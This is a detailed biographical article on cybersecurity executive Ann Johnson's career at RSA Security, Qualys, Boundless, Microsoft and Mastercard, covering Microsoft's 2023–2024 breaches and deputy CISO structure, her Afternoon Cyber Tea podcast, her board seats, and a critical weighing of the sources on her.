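# Ann Johnson: a career in cybersecurity at RSA Security, Microsoft and Mastercard

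## Career before Microsoft (to 2015)

Ann Johnson is an American cybersecurity executive who leads Security Solutions at the payments company Mastercard as an executive vice president. She also sits on its management committee, according to the company's profile of her, *Ann Johnson*. She still held the post on 20 October 2026, when she commented on a new product in Help Net Security's *Mastercard helps banks assess stablecoin risks before funds move* (2026). She came to Mastercard from Microsoft, and before Microsoft she spent fifteen years at three smaller companies: RSA Security, Qualys and Boundless.

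At Microsoft she became a deputy to the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data. The CISO's job used to be mostly governance, which means setting security rules and enforcing them. Kevin Townsend writes in SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* that it now also covers legal compliance, the safety of the software a company builds, work with the heads of other departments, and AI.

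A security operations centre is the team that monitors an organisation's systems hour by hour for attacks and responds to them. If someone signs in to an accountant's account at three in the morning from a country where the firm has no staff, an analyst in the centre sees the alert, decides whether the accountant is travelling or an intruder has the password, and locks the account if necessary. The CISO decides how many analysts to employ and answers to the board if they miss something.

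### From law to computer sales

Johnson grew up in southern Utah and intended from childhood to be a lawyer. She told WiCyS, a non-profit for women in cybersecurity, that she began at a community college on a speech and debate scholarship. She later transferred, and she holds a bachelor's degree in communication and political science from Weber State University.

A law school accepted Johnson and offered her a scholarship, according to *At the crossroads of AI, cybersecurity and commerce* (Rubin, 2026), an interview for Mastercard's newsroom shortly before she started there on 4 May 2026. She moved to Los Angeles instead, and her explanations differ a little. In The Irish Times' *‘We need to get rid of passwords’*, she said she had weighed up the money and meant to go back to law school once she could afford to. In The CyberWire's podcast interview *Ann Johnson* (2021), she said she had decided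 over a summer that she no longer wanted to be a lawyer, though she also told herself she would return to school.

Her first job in technology was on the sales floor of a computer store, which The Irish Times describes as an Apple education reseller. She told The CyberWire that she knew she could talk to people and had used a personal computer, and that this was enough. The job fits Rubin's outline of her career, which starts in education technology and moves to healthcare technology. Rubin put Johnson's career at 38 years in April 2026, so it began in about 1988. She took every course her employer would pay for and earned certifications from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. She worked in networking and then data storage before joining RSA. This account relies on her own recollection, because the company filings that cover her career begin only in 2000.

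### RSA Security (2000 to 2013)

Johnson's move into security began with an RSA hardware token, which her employer had given her for connecting to the company network from outside the office. The token generates a one-time password that the user enters as a second proof of identity, so a thief who has stolen only the ordinary password cannot get in. RSA later sold a version shaped like a bank card to financial firms for their customers (RSA, 2008). Johnson told SecurityWeek that she learned everything she could about how the token worked and then applied to RSA. The company hired her in 2000.

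Johnson gave The CyberWire a different account of how she started, saying that she was fascinated by public key infrastructure, the system for issuing pairs of linked encryption keys and confirming who owns them, and began in security as an architect and specialist in it. It is unclear where this work fits in her career. She told WiCyS that she had "no background" when she went to join RSA, which would mean she did the encryption work there, but Qualys' *Form 8-K* (2013), a disclosure to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists her as an area vice president at RSA from 2000 to December 2010. Qualys may have listed her final rank for the whole decade, but this is a guess.

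Her later titles are clearer. From December 2010 until she left, Johnson was vice president of worldwide sales, identity protection and verification and global accounts at RSA, by then the security division of the data storage company EMC. When she left, Qualys (2013) announced her appointment and said she had spent 13 years at RSA. Johnson said 14 in the CyberWire interview, but the dates in the filing fit 13 better.

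The "identity protection and verification" in her title referred to a set of products for banks and card issuers. RSA (2009) described how they worked in an announcement about HDFC Bank, a large Indian bank. Customers visiting the bank's website saw a personal picture and caption, chosen in advance, as evidence that the site was genuine. Software in the background assessed the risk of each login or payment from the device, the customer's usual behaviour and fraud reports from other banks. Customers noticed this check only if the risk was high, when they had to answer challenge questions or confirm the transaction by telephone.

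A second service targeted the fake bank websites that fraudsters use to trick people into entering their passwords. Analysts at RSA's Anti-Fraud Command Center worked around the clock to get these sites shut down, which took about five to seven hours for HDFC Bank. The suite also checked online card purchases through the card networks' own schemes, including MasterCard SecureCode, so Johnson was selling protection for Mastercard payments well before she worked at the company. RSA claimed more than 225 million users for the login product and over 20 billion authenticated transactions for the card product. These figures come from RSA's own publicity, but they do show that this was a large business by 2009.

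Rubin wrote that Johnson built the business, but Mastercard had every reason to present its new executive generously. Much of the technology came from Cyota, an online anti-fraud company that RSA bought for $145 million, according to Tech Monitor. RSA built its login product on Cyota's. Chris Young, who had led the acquisition, ran the resulting division. In American Banker's *RSA*, the company's marketing chief said Young would continue to run it after the sale to EMC. Johnson's title from 2010 put her in charge of selling these products worldwide. She may well have built up the sales, but there is better evidence that she led them.

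Johnson told The Irish Times that, while working in sales at RSA, she spent a summer "talking to every bank around the world" about the breach of their tokens, and put on "a really thick coat" each day so as not to take the shouting personally. This was probably in 2011, when intruders stole data about RSA's tokens. The newspaper placed it in the summer of the 2017 WannaCry and Petya malware outbreaks, but Johnson had left RSA in 2013.

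### Qualys and Boundless (2013 to 2015)

On 11 November 2013, Qualys announced that Johnson would become its president and chief operating officer. The Californian company sells a cloud service that scans customers' computers and websites for weaknesses an attacker could use, and it had more than 6,000 customers at the time. Johnson started on 25 November, in charge of global sales, business development and customer support. Philippe Courtot, the chairman and chief executive, gave up the title of president to her.

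She stayed a little over five months. Qualys' *Form 8-K* (2014) reports that she left both posts on 2 May 2014 and that Courtot resumed his duties as president the same day. A letter attached to the filing treats her departure as a resignation, but Qualys gave no reason for it.

Qualys' *Definitive Proxy Statement*, sent to shareholders eleven days before Johnson left the company, lists her 2013 pay as $1,858,296 for about five weeks' work. Nearly all of that, $1,812,655, was the estimated value of stock options that would vest only if she stayed. The first quarter of them would have vested after a year, but she left before then and kept none.

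Her next employer, Boundless, was a New York company outside the security industry. It made open-source mapping software, whose code anyone may use and change for free, and charged for help with it. The company had begun inside a non-profit, OpenPlans, and took the name Boundless in September 2013, as Geo Week News' *OpenGeo now Boundless* (2013) reported. In Xconomy's *With $5M for Open-Source Mapping Tools, Boundless to Make New Hires*, the company's marketing chief suggested that a government agency could use the software to map whom a hurricane might affect and where to evacuate as information about its route comes in. The company had about 60 employees.

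Boundless (2014) announced on 24 September that it had "recently named" Johnson chief executive, so she took over within four and a half months of leaving Qualys. She was still in charge on 15 October 2015, when Boundless (2015) reported that revenue had grown by more than 45% in a year and bookings had more than doubled. The company did not publish the amounts, and a small firm can double its bookings with a few contracts. On 3 December 2015 Boundless (2015) named Andrew Dearing, until then its vice president of professional services, as acting chief executive, without mentioning Johnson. She left at some point in the seven weeks between the two releases and joined Microsoft the same year.

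Mastercard's profile of Johnson lists RSA and Qualys but not the mapping software company Boundless, and the "26 years in cyber" in Rubin's interview includes her time there.

### The industry as she describes it

Johnson has her own history of the field she entered in 2000, which she set out for Rubin in phases.

In the first period, security meant keeping intruders out. Companies put firewalls, which block unwanted connections, around their networks and largely trusted whatever was inside. Someone who got in with a stolen password could then move from the sales files to the payroll. Johnson likes to say, as she told WiCyS, that companies in those days spent more on coffee than on security. She gives no figures, so the remark is better taken as a joke with a point than as a statistic.

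According to Johnson, the industry moved to "assumed breach" from about 2010 to 2012. Defenders began to assume that an attacker was already inside the network, and they tried to find the attacker quickly and limit the damage. One way to limit the damage is to divide the network into sections, so that an intruder who has taken over the receptionist's computer cannot reach the payroll server from it.

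The third phase is zero trust, which she dates to about 2018 or 2019. In this approach, a system checks every user, device and program and gives each only the access it needs. Being on the office network gives no extra access. For example, a salesperson using a company laptop can open the customer list but not the payroll, and may not be able to open even the list from a borrowed machine. In 2026 she added another shift, back to building security in from the start.

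If Johnson means the idea of zero trust, the date she gives for it is too late. The analyst John Kindervag set out the idea in Forrester's *No More Chewy Centers* (14 September 2010), and ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) treats that paper as the generally accepted origin of the term. The term may be older. Virtualization Review's *After Vendor Hype, Forrester Publishes Its Own Definition of 'Zero Trust'* (2022) repeats a Wikipedia claim that Stephen Paul Marsh coined it in a 1994 doctoral thesis.

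She probably means the time when companies took the idea seriously. Kindervag recalled in IT Brew's *How John Kindervag got the last laugh on zero trust* (2025) that the first reactions were "that's a dumb idea". Virtualization Review reported that by early 2022 so many vendors were selling their own versions that Forrester felt it had to publish a definition. Both accounts are consistent with the idea taking off around 2018 or 2019, but neither proves it.

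The phases also overlap more than her account suggests. In his 2010 paper, Kindervag already warned of intruders who collect information unnoticed for "weeks, months, or even years", which is the premise of assumed breach. The RSA product that banks were using in 2009 already assessed the risk of each login. Her dates are most useful as a record of what security companies and their customers were discussing at the time, which she was well placed to hear as a head of sales.

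### A sales career in a technical field

Nearly all her jobs in this period were in sales or general management. She sold computers in a store, ran sales at RSA, led sales and customer support at Qualys, and then managed a small company. When Qualys introduced her to investors, it praised her record of "building and leading high-performing global sales operations". None of the jobs listed in Qualys's filings or Boundless's announcements made her responsible for defending an employer's own network, which is a CISO's job.

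She is open about this and uses it to argue that people can enter the field without a technical security background. She told SecurityWeek that cybersecurity also employs marketers, lawyers and personnel staff, and that newcomers should work out where their existing skills fit, then learn the fundamentals through courses and conferences. She told WiCyS that employers could not fill some three million vacancies worldwide if they hired only people with science or engineering degrees and five to seven years' experience. In 2021 she told The CyberWire that she paid each year for five people, many of them newcomers or career changers, to attend Black Hat, a large security conference.

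Mark Russinovich, a fellow deputy CISO at Microsoft with a doctorate in computer engineering, partly agreed with her in the same SecurityWeek article. He thought a CISO could do well with less technical depth than he has, but that some technical understanding would "always be crucial". Johnson's history is closer to his position than her advice suggests. She had no technical degree, but by the time RSA hired her she had spent about twelve years around computers and networks and had earned certifications along the way.

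## Posts at Microsoft and the move to Mastercard (2015 to 2026)

Microsoft recruited Johnson in 2015 because she knew how to talk to customers about security. In a Microsoft interview with three of its deputy CISOs, she recalled that the company had made some acquisitions and that customers urgently wanted to protect their data in Office and Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. She said Microsoft did not know how to discuss this with them. She stayed for about ten years and held six known titles.

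| Title at Microsoft | Dates |
|---|---|
| General manager, Enterprise Cybersecurity Group | 2015 to 2017 |
| Vice president, enterprise and cybersecurity | 2017 to 2018 |
| Corporate vice president, Cybersecurity Solutions Group | Probably from 2018; in post by 28 February 2019 and still there on 20 February 2020 |
| Corporate vice president, security, compliance and identity business development | In post by the end of 2020 |
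| Corporate vice president and deputy CISO | In post by 3 May 2024; someone else had the job by 15 December 2025 |
| Executive security advisor | Undated, probably her last post |

### From sales to business development

Microsoft announced the Enterprise Cybersecurity Group on 17 November 2015 in *Enterprise security for our mobile first cloud first world* (2015). Johnson left Boundless between mid-October and early December that year, so she probably arrived while the group was forming or soon afterwards. Her exact start date is unknown.

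The group sold security products and advice. Susan Hauser, the corporate vice president whose team it joined, wrote in a Microsoft post that the group would help companies and public bodies get more protection from the Microsoft products they already had. For example, a hospital that ran Windows and Office could ask for help monitoring its network for threats and responding to a break-in. Hauser favoured the "assumed breach" approach, which Johnson dates to a few years earlier.

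Microsoft's *AI and cybercrime* gives Johnson's title as "Vice President, Enterprise & Cybersecurity" in an interview at the 2017 Interpol World congress in Singapore, where she also gave a keynote speech. The title is similar to her first one, which suggests that she had been promoted within the same business.

N-able (2023), a software company on whose board Johnson sat, told its shareholders that she had been a corporate vice president at Microsoft, a senior rank below executive vice president, since 2018. This is the best evidence for her promotion. However, N-able gave her title for the whole period as head of business development, while posts on Microsoft's official blog from February 2019 and February 2020 list her as corporate vice president of the Cybersecurity Solutions Group. N-able seems to have combined her latest title with the year she reached the rank.

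An interview with Shira Rubinoff for the publisher Packt also suggests that the promotion came in 2018. In it, Johnson said she had spent three years at Microsoft. Her title in the introduction is corporate vice president, though Packt may have written the introduction later. The month of the promotion is unknown.

She told Rubinoff she was responsible for Microsoft's security and compliance business worldwide. That included direct sales, public advocacy and the incident response practice, whose staff help customers after an attack. Of her jobs at Microsoft, this one most resembles her work at RSA and Qualys.

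Later in 2020 she moved away from day-to-day selling. According to a ChIPs Network speaker biography from that year, she was in charge of long-term investment and partnerships for security, compliance and identity. For example, a bank that uses Microsoft's software for signing in and another company's firewall may want to see alerts from both on one screen. The two suppliers then have to agree on how their products will work together, and such agreements are typical of business development. By November 2021 her title also included the word "management", according to N-able (2021), but her work seems to have stayed much the same.

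N-able's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), sent out on 14 April 2026, still described her as head of business development, a job she had already left, and omitted the deputy CISO post. Her biography in it is almost word for word the one from 2023, and it still calls an advisory appointment from that version "recent". N-able's filings are useful for her early promotions at Microsoft, but they are a poor guide to what she was doing when the company sent them out.

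### The breaches and the Secure Future Initiative

Johnson became a deputy CISO after two serious attacks on Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted. GeekWire put the number of victims at more than 500 people and 22 organisations. *Microsoft adds security chiefs to product groups in wake of hackings*, a May 2024 Bloomberg report by Bass and Martin, lists the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, among the victims. The hackers allegedly got in with an access tool stolen from Microsoft.

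In November 2023 Microsoft began the Secure Future Initiative, a programme to overhaul the security of its products and systems. Bass and Martin called it the company's most significant security plan since 2002, when Bill Gates stopped work on Windows and told engineers to put safety ahead of new features. Igor Tsyganskiy became Microsoft's global CISO a month after the initiative began. He had spent seven years running technology at Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund.

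The second attack became public in January 2024. A Russian state-sponsored group had read the email of Microsoft's senior executives, and GeekWire reported that the group later accessed some of the company's source code. Microsoft assigned thousands of engineers to the problem.

In April the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyber incidents, published its report on the Chinese attack. The board described Microsoft's security culture as "inadequate" and called for urgent reforms. The same month, Senator Ron Wyden proposed mandatory security standards for collaboration software, citing what he called Microsoft's "shambolic cybersecurity".

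The initiative began five months before the board's report, although SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push* presents it as a response to the report. Microsoft responded to the report by expanding the initiative in May 2024. It organised the work into six areas, including protecting passwords and encryption keys, monitoring for threats and responding to incidents, and tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security. In a document answering the board's recommendations, Microsoft (2024) listed a new governance body of deputy CISOs, so the connection between the government's criticism and Johnson's next job is fairly direct.

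By September, Microsoft said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the effort, though it is hard to know what a company of that size counts as security work. Senior leaders reviewed progress every week, and the board received a report every quarter.

### Deputy CISO (2024 to 2025)

When Bass and Martin reported the new posts at the start of May 2024, Johnson was the only deputy they could name, because Microsoft declined to identify the deputies it was placing in its product groups. She was deputy CISO for "customer outreach and regulated industries" and reported to Tsyganskiy. Microsoft told Bloomberg that she would focus on talking to customers about the company's own security. She may have started before the report, since Igor Sakhnov, the deputy for identity, told Microsoft that he had been in his post since April.

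By September, Johnson's responsibilities had changed. She led the Customer Security Management Office, and Damon Becknel was responsible for regulated industries, which include banking and healthcare. IT Brew's *Microsoft, focused on cybersecurity, brings in 13 new deputy CISOs* lists Becknel among four deputies who were new to the company, while the other nine were existing staff with adjusted duties. Johnson most likely covered regulated industries until Microsoft hired someone for the role. Becknel told Microsoft that his job was to help its divisions comply with regulations, partly by borrowing good practice from customers in those industries.

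Sources differ on the number of deputies. GeekWire published Microsoft's full list of 13 names in September 2024. In a later interview with Johnson and Russinovich, SecurityWeek put the number introduced "through 2024" at 14. Microsoft may have added a deputy after September, or SecurityWeek may have counted Tsyganskiy himself.

#### Two reporting lines

Tsyganskiy chaired a Cybersecurity Governance Council, which set priorities for the Secure Future Initiative and checked the results. His deputies specialized in particular parts of the company. Those attached to a product reported to both Tsyganskiy and the executive in charge of that product. For example, Mark Russinovich, the deputy for Azure, reported to Tsyganskiy and to Scott Guthrie, who led the cloud and AI division and reported to the chief executive, Satya Nadella.

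Suppose Russinovich's team finds a weakness in Azure that will take a month to repair and delay a new feature. He can take it to Guthrie, who controls the engineers' time, and to Tsyganskiy, the CISO, who can compare it with risks elsewhere in Microsoft. Tsyganskiy will then know about the problem even if Guthrie would rather ship the feature. If Russinovich reported only to Guthrie, the decision might never leave the product group. Tsyganskiy would still know about the weakness if Russinovich reported only to him, but he would have to persuade someone else's engineers to fix it.

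Some deputies' work extended beyond a single product. Russinovich was also responsible for the core of Microsoft's operating systems and for the engineering systems the whole company uses to build its software.

#### Johnson's part

Johnson ran what she called the "front door" to the CISO's organisation and had no product of her own. She told SecurityWeek that customers regularly asked how Microsoft secured itself, how it hunted for intruders and which products it used. A bank's security chief who wanted to compare the bank's defences with Microsoft's would start with her team, and she could bring in Russinovich if the conversation turned to the details of Azure.

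Microsoft had just suffered two embarrassing attacks and needed someone to explain to customers what it was doing about them. The post suited Johnson, whom Microsoft had hired nine years earlier. The work resembled what she had done one summer at RSA, when she talked to angry banks about the breach of their tokens.

She did have some duties inside the company. According to her biography for the August 2024 Black Hat conference, she was also in charge of security risk, standards and governance for Microsoft's sales and partner organisation. She told Microsoft that her office also included the team that created security training for all employees. These are the first duties in her documented career that involved protecting her own employer, though her share of that work was much smaller than that of Russinovich or of Geoff Belknap, the deputy who looked after Microsoft's core network.

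### The case for dividing the job

Johnson argued that one person could no longer do the whole job of CISO at Microsoft. Tsyganskiy ran the security programme, dealt with governance, risk and compliance, and met senior people in companies and governments around the world. She told SecurityWeek that all CISOs have a broad job, but that with Microsoft's range of products, platforms and customers, "the job is too complex". Russinovich agreed, saying that some decisions about risk need deep knowledge of a product and long conversations with its engineers, and that nobody can know everything Microsoft makes that well.

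She compared the deputies with the business information security officers at large global banks. A bank might have one officer for retail customers and another for wealthy clients, and each officer knows that business and its risks. She said more organisations were adopting similar structures as they grew. She also thought most of Microsoft's deputies would be called CISOs anywhere else.

The comparison works well for Russinovich, whose area is bigger than many whole companies. It works less well for Johnson's post, since a bank's officer for retail customers looks after the security of that business, while her main task was to speak for the CISO's office. Her argument is also mainly about size. A company with one product and a security team of twenty has little reason to copy Microsoft, and SecurityWeek's Kevin Townsend recommended the model mainly to larger and more complex companies. He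 interviewed only two people for the article, both deputies in the system he was assessing.

Outside criticism was mostly about the wider programme. Bass and Martin reported that some rivals, customers and government officials doubted the Secure Future Initiative would go far enough, without singling out the deputies.

The deputy system may have a weakness, however. In the biographies GeekWire published, several deputies also ran engineering for the products they were meant to oversee. Sakhnov led teams building parts of Microsoft's identity software, and Naresh Kannan ran core engineering for OneDrive and SharePoint while serving as deputy CISO for both. People in that position know where the problems are and can get them fixed quickly. But they also have their own deadlines to meet and may be slow to report flaws in their team's work, which would make their reporting line to Tsyganskiy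 less useful.

### Leaving Microsoft

The episode page for Screaming in the Cloud's *The Latest on Microsoft Security with Ann Johnson* (2025) still gives her title as deputy CISO for the Customer Security Management Office. Before the end of the year, Tsyganskiy had given that job to Sherrod DeGrippo, previously Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy. In the same reorganisation, he made Belknap and Michael Srihari "operating CISOs", with broader responsibilities for defending the company. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense* reported the changes but not where Johnson went next. The article has no clear date, but Pandagle's *Recent Cybersecurity Appointments Highlight Leadership Shifts Across Enterprise and Government* (2025) listed the promotions on 15 December 2025.

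This leaves a gap of more than four months before Mastercard announced her appointment. Mastercard's profile of her also lists the role of "executive security advisor" at Microsoft, without dates. She probably held it during the gap, since a move into an advisory role would be normal after handing over to DeGrippo, but this is an inference from the order of events.

Johnson's last day at Microsoft is also unknown. On 23 April 2026, Rubin already called her a "former" corporate vice president and deputy CISO. Johnson may have left by then, or Rubin may have had her start date at Mastercard in mind.

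### Mastercard (from May 2026)

Mastercard announced on 23 April 2026 that Johnson would lead Security Solutions from 4 May. She replaced Johan Gerber, who moved to a new role in Core Payments at Mastercard on 1 May. Rubin linked the two appointments to Mastercard's plans to strengthen its payment networks and to grow in AI, data and cybersecurity. Neither Johnson nor Microsoft has said why she left, but she told Rubin that she was attracted to the new job by the chance to protect commerce and financial transactions, and called it "a great match for me".

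She is responsible for Mastercard's worldwide strategy for customers and partners in security, fraud, identity, disputes and "post-purchase experience". A dispute can arise when, for example, a cardholder sees an unfamiliar charge and asks the bank for the money back. The bank then has to find out whether a thief used the card or the customer forgot a subscription. Post-purchase services can settle some of these cases early, for example by showing the customer a clearer description of the purchase.

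The Mastercard job is commercial, much closer to her work at RSA than to a CISO's. The description covers what Mastercard offers to banks, merchants and other customers, and doesn't include defending Mastercard's own network. Partnerships are a large part of the job, as they were in her business development role at Microsoft. She told Rubin that she would need to identify which merchants, banks, technology companies and regulators Mastercard should work with, and that both sides had to benefit.

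There is less evidence about what she has done since. Human Security, where she is a board member, has updated her title, but its text matches Mastercard's profile and so does not independently confirm her duties. N-able's *Form 8-K* (2026) records that she resigned from its board on 7 May, three days after starting at Mastercard, and not over any disagreement. In October she commented publicly on Mastercard's new service for assessing stablecoin risks, which falls within her remit, though her part in developing it is unclear.

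## Podcast, board seats and recognition

From early 2020, Johnson also hosted Afternoon Cyber Tea, an interview podcast published by Microsoft. She usually talked to one guest for about half an hour, and new episodes normally came out every second Tuesday.

### Afternoon Cyber Tea

The exact launch date is unknown, but Microsoft (2020) introduced the second episode on 10 February 2020, so the podcast began in the first weeks of that year or shortly before. In a post for Microsoft, Johnson wrote that her first guest was Marc Goodman, a former Los Angeles police officer who wrote *Future Crimes*. They discussed the growing number of internet-connected devices in people's homes and what this means for the people who defend them. The second guest was Jane Frankland, who had founded a company that tests its clients' defences by trying to break in.

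Johnson announced in a 2021 blog post, *Afternoon Cyber Tea*, that a new season of her podcast would start on 15 June. On 5 October the podcast joined the network of The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news publisher. The CyberWire (2021) called it "long-running", though it was probably less than two years old. Microsoft continued to produce the podcast.

The hundredth episode, on 27 June 2024, was a 14-minute compilation of clips from earlier interviews. The podcast then stopped for eight months. Johnson had recently become a deputy CISO, which may explain the break, but this is a guess. The eighth season opened on 25 February 2025 with Igor Tsyganskiy, Microsoft's global CISO and Johnson's boss. Episode 124, on 3 February 2026, featured Rob Suárez, the CISO of the health insurer CareFirst BlueCross BlueShield.

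#### Why the episode counts differ

Podcast directories give different episode counts for Microsoft's *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson*. One listed 101 episodes as of February 2025, when the official numbering had reached 100, because it included a trailer. Another lists 134 items, although the newest episode is number 130. The four extra items are most likely two trailers from February 2025 and two repeats from July 2025, which are outside the main numbering. CastFox lists 132, so it may leave out either the trailers or the repeats.

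Johnson had recorded at most 126 new interview episodes of Microsoft's *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson* by the end of April 2026. That count excludes episode 76, which is a repeat, and episodes 77, 100 and 122, which are compilations. Episode 122 is The CyberWire's *The Best of Afternoon Cyber Tea 2025* (2026).

#### Guests and audience

Microsoft aimed the podcast at senior executives and other decision makers, many of whom have no technical training. Johnson's guests often talked about people and management. For example, Jules Okafor, who ran a security awareness firm, told her that many security projects fail because the organisation never tells staff what they have to do or what results to expect.

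Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, studies whether employees feel safe enough to speak up at work. This matters in security because an employee who clicks a malicious link may hide the mistake for fear of punishment, which gives the attacker more time. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their details have leaked in a data breach. He described falling for a phishing message himself. Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University discussed why security tools are often too hard for ordinary people to use. Fabio Catassi, the chief information officer of the shipping company MSC, explained how a security failure at sea can disrupt supply chains as well as data.

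It is hard to tell how many people listened. CastFox estimates 3,300 to 20,000 listeners per new episode, based on the podcast's chart positions in Australia, South Africa, Thailand and Ireland. The estimate doesn't use any chart from the United States, where Johnson and most of her guests worked. CastFox also wrongly lists the podcast as publishing about twice a week, when new episodes came out about once every two weeks.

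#### Microsoft's part in it

The CyberWire's page for *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson* lists Microsoft as the podcast's creator. A disclaimer there says that Microsoft and Johnson do not necessarily share guests' opinions. It does not cover Johnson's own remarks, which she made as a Microsoft executive on a Microsoft programme.

At least four of her guests in 2025 were Microsoft executives. Besides Tsyganskiy, they included Frank Shaw, the head of communications, and Amy Hogan-Burney, who worked on customer trust and security. These interviews are useful evidence of how Microsoft wanted to present its security work, but much weaker evidence of how well the work was going, since Johnson had little reason to press her own boss on Microsoft's failures.

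Microsoft also changed its description of the podcast. The version The CyberWire published in October 2021 named AI, machine learning and the internet of things (everyday devices, such as cameras and thermostats, that connect to the internet). The later version mentions only "emerging technologies".

The newer wording appears with Johnson's deputy CISO title, so Microsoft probably rewrote the text when it updated her job title. The podcast still covered AI. A trailer for the eighth season mentioned it, and several guests discussed it in 2025 and 2026.

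#### After she left Microsoft

The latest known episode, number 130, is The CyberWire's *Building Resilience in a World of Constant Threats*, with Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology. It came out on 28 April 2026, six days before Johnson started at Mastercard. Neither Microsoft nor The CyberWire seems to have announced that the podcast will end, pause or change hosts.

The podcast probably ended with episode 130, at least with Johnson as host. It had published every two weeks since the start of the year, but one directory still listed that episode as the newest 27 days after its release, so it had missed at least one regular release date. Microsoft owned the programme, so Johnson could not simply take it to Mastercard. However, the podcast had previously returned after an eight-month break, so a few missed weeks do not prove that it ended.

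On 29 July 2026, The CyberWire's *A Farewell from Sherrod* (2026) announced that Sherrod DeGrippo, host of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, was leaving Microsoft and that a new season would follow with other presenters. DeGrippo had taken over Johnson's deputy CISO job the year before. If Microsoft made a similar announcement about Afternoon Cyber Tea, it attracted little notice.

### Company boards

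Johnson has been both a director and an adviser. A company's directors vote on its major decisions, can replace its chief executive and have legal duties to its shareholders. Advisers offer opinions and contacts but have no vote. A start-up might ask an adviser how to sell to banks, for example, but it doesn't have to follow the advice.

Her best-documented directorship was at N-able, which makes software for managed service providers, firms that look after other companies' computers. A dental practice with ten computers, for example, might pay such a firm to keep them updated and backed up. The firm could use N-able's software to do this for hundreds of clients at once, so an intruder who got into the software might be able to reach all of those clients.

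Johnson joined N-able's board on 3 November 2021. N-able set up a cybersecurity committee at the same time and made her one of its three members. The committee oversaw the security of the company's products and operations but did not carry out the work itself. This gave her some responsibility for an organisation's defences more than two years before she became a deputy CISO.

Mastercard's profile of Johnson does not mention N-able because she has left that company's board. According to N-able's *Proxy Statement* (2026), her term would have run until the 2027 annual meeting, but she resigned on 7 May 2026. Her resignation took effect immediately and also covered any committees she served on, according to N-able's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Her new job is the obvious explanation for the timing, though the filing does not mention it.

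Mastercard's profile of Johnson lists two current directorships, at Human Security and Datavant. Human Security, formerly White Ops, detects bots, programs that imitate human users to click on adverts or buy up concert tickets, for example. Bot detection is close to the fraud protection she sold at RSA. Johnson was on the company's board by November 2021, and it still lists her as a director with her Mastercard title.

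Datavant helps hospitals, insurers and researchers exchange health records. Johnson had joined its board by 2025, when Screaming in the Cloud listed the seat in its notes to an interview with her. Her start dates at both companies are unknown.

She was also on the board of Seattle Humane, an animal welfare charity, in November 2021. Neither the 2025 interview notes nor Mastercard's profile lists the position, so she may have stepped down.

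### Advisory roles

Much less information is available about her advisory work. Companies listed on a stock exchange must report when directors join and leave, but no company has to do so for advisers. The table gives the dates when a source listed Johnson in each role, which may not be when she started or finished.

| Organisation | What it does | When a source listed her |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) | Helps banks and other financial firms warn each other about cyberattacks | November 2021 and April 2026 |
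| Executive Women's Forum | Connects women who work in information security, risk and privacy | November 2021 and April 2026 |
| HYPR | Sells sign-in technology that replaces passwords | April 2026 |
| Cybersecurity Ventures | Publishes research and news about the security industry | 2023 and April 2026 |
| M12 | Invests in young companies on Microsoft's behalf | Undated |
| Security Advisor Alliance | Encourages young people to take up careers in cybersecurity | Undated |
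| Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | Supports cybersecurity education in Washington state | 2025 |
| Signal Cyber Museum Society | Supports a museum, to judge by its name | 2025 |

The April 2026 dates all come from N-able's proxy statement, whose biography of Johnson was years out of date, so she may have left some of those roles well before then. The role at HYPR fits her public views, since she had told The Irish Times that passwords should be eliminated.

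M12, Microsoft's venture capital fund, lists Johnson as an adviser but still describes her as Microsoft's head of security business development, a job she had left by May 2024. She may well have stopped advising the fund when she left Microsoft.

An older biography from the Victory Fund, a political campaign group, says Johnson serves "on the boards and as a board advisor" of the Security Advisor Alliance, FS-ISAC and the Executive Women's Forum, but doesn't specify her role at each. N-able's 2021 announcement shows that she was an adviser at the last two, so she was probably an adviser at the Security Advisor Alliance too.

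Mastercard's profile lists only her directorships, so the absence of her advisory roles is not evidence that she has given them up.

### Awards, keynotes and authorship

Johnson's biographies include praise for her reputation, but those from Mastercard, Human Security, M12 and the Victory Fund list no awards. She may have received some, but readers can't verify an award without knowing its name and the body that gave it.

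Her keynote speeches are better documented, although by Microsoft rather than the organisers. She spoke at Interpol World in 2017, and Microsoft announced that she would give a keynote at the RSA Conference in San Francisco on 26 February 2020. The conference is one of the security industry's largest events and takes its name from her former employer.

In "Why your people are still your best cyber defense", she planned to argue that the companies that recover best from cyberattacks have good people as well as the right technology. This is also a theme of her podcast.

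A keynote at a large conference is a prominent slot, but it is a different kind of recognition from a prize, because trade conferences often give speaking slots to their sponsors and to the industry's biggest companies. Johnson was one of Microsoft's most senior security executives at the time, so the invitation may have owed as much to her employer as to her. Microsoft's post appeared 16 days before the event, so it is evidence only that she was due to speak.

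Johnson's older biographies call her a "digital author". The phrase appears in N-able's 2021 announcement, the Victory Fund's biography and her speaker page for Microsoft Ignite, Microsoft's own conference. None of them names a book, and the phrase most likely refers to her online articles, such as the posts about Afternoon Cyber Tea that she wrote for Microsoft's security blog. Mastercard calls her an "author", which could give the impression that she has written a book. It seems to have dropped the word "digital" when it shortened the text.

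### How far to trust the biographies

Conferences and boards usually ask speakers and directors for a biography and publish it with few changes. The speaker, the director or an employer's publicity staff normally writes it. Johnson's biographies show clear signs of this, since M12's shares whole sentences with N-able's proxy statement, as Human Security's does with Mastercard's. Matching biographies therefore count as one source.

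The copies also go out of date at different speeds, because Johnson may send a new version to one organisation while another keeps the old one for years. In 2026, for example, N-able said she had "recently" joined the advisers of Cybersecurity Ventures, although she had joined about three years earlier.

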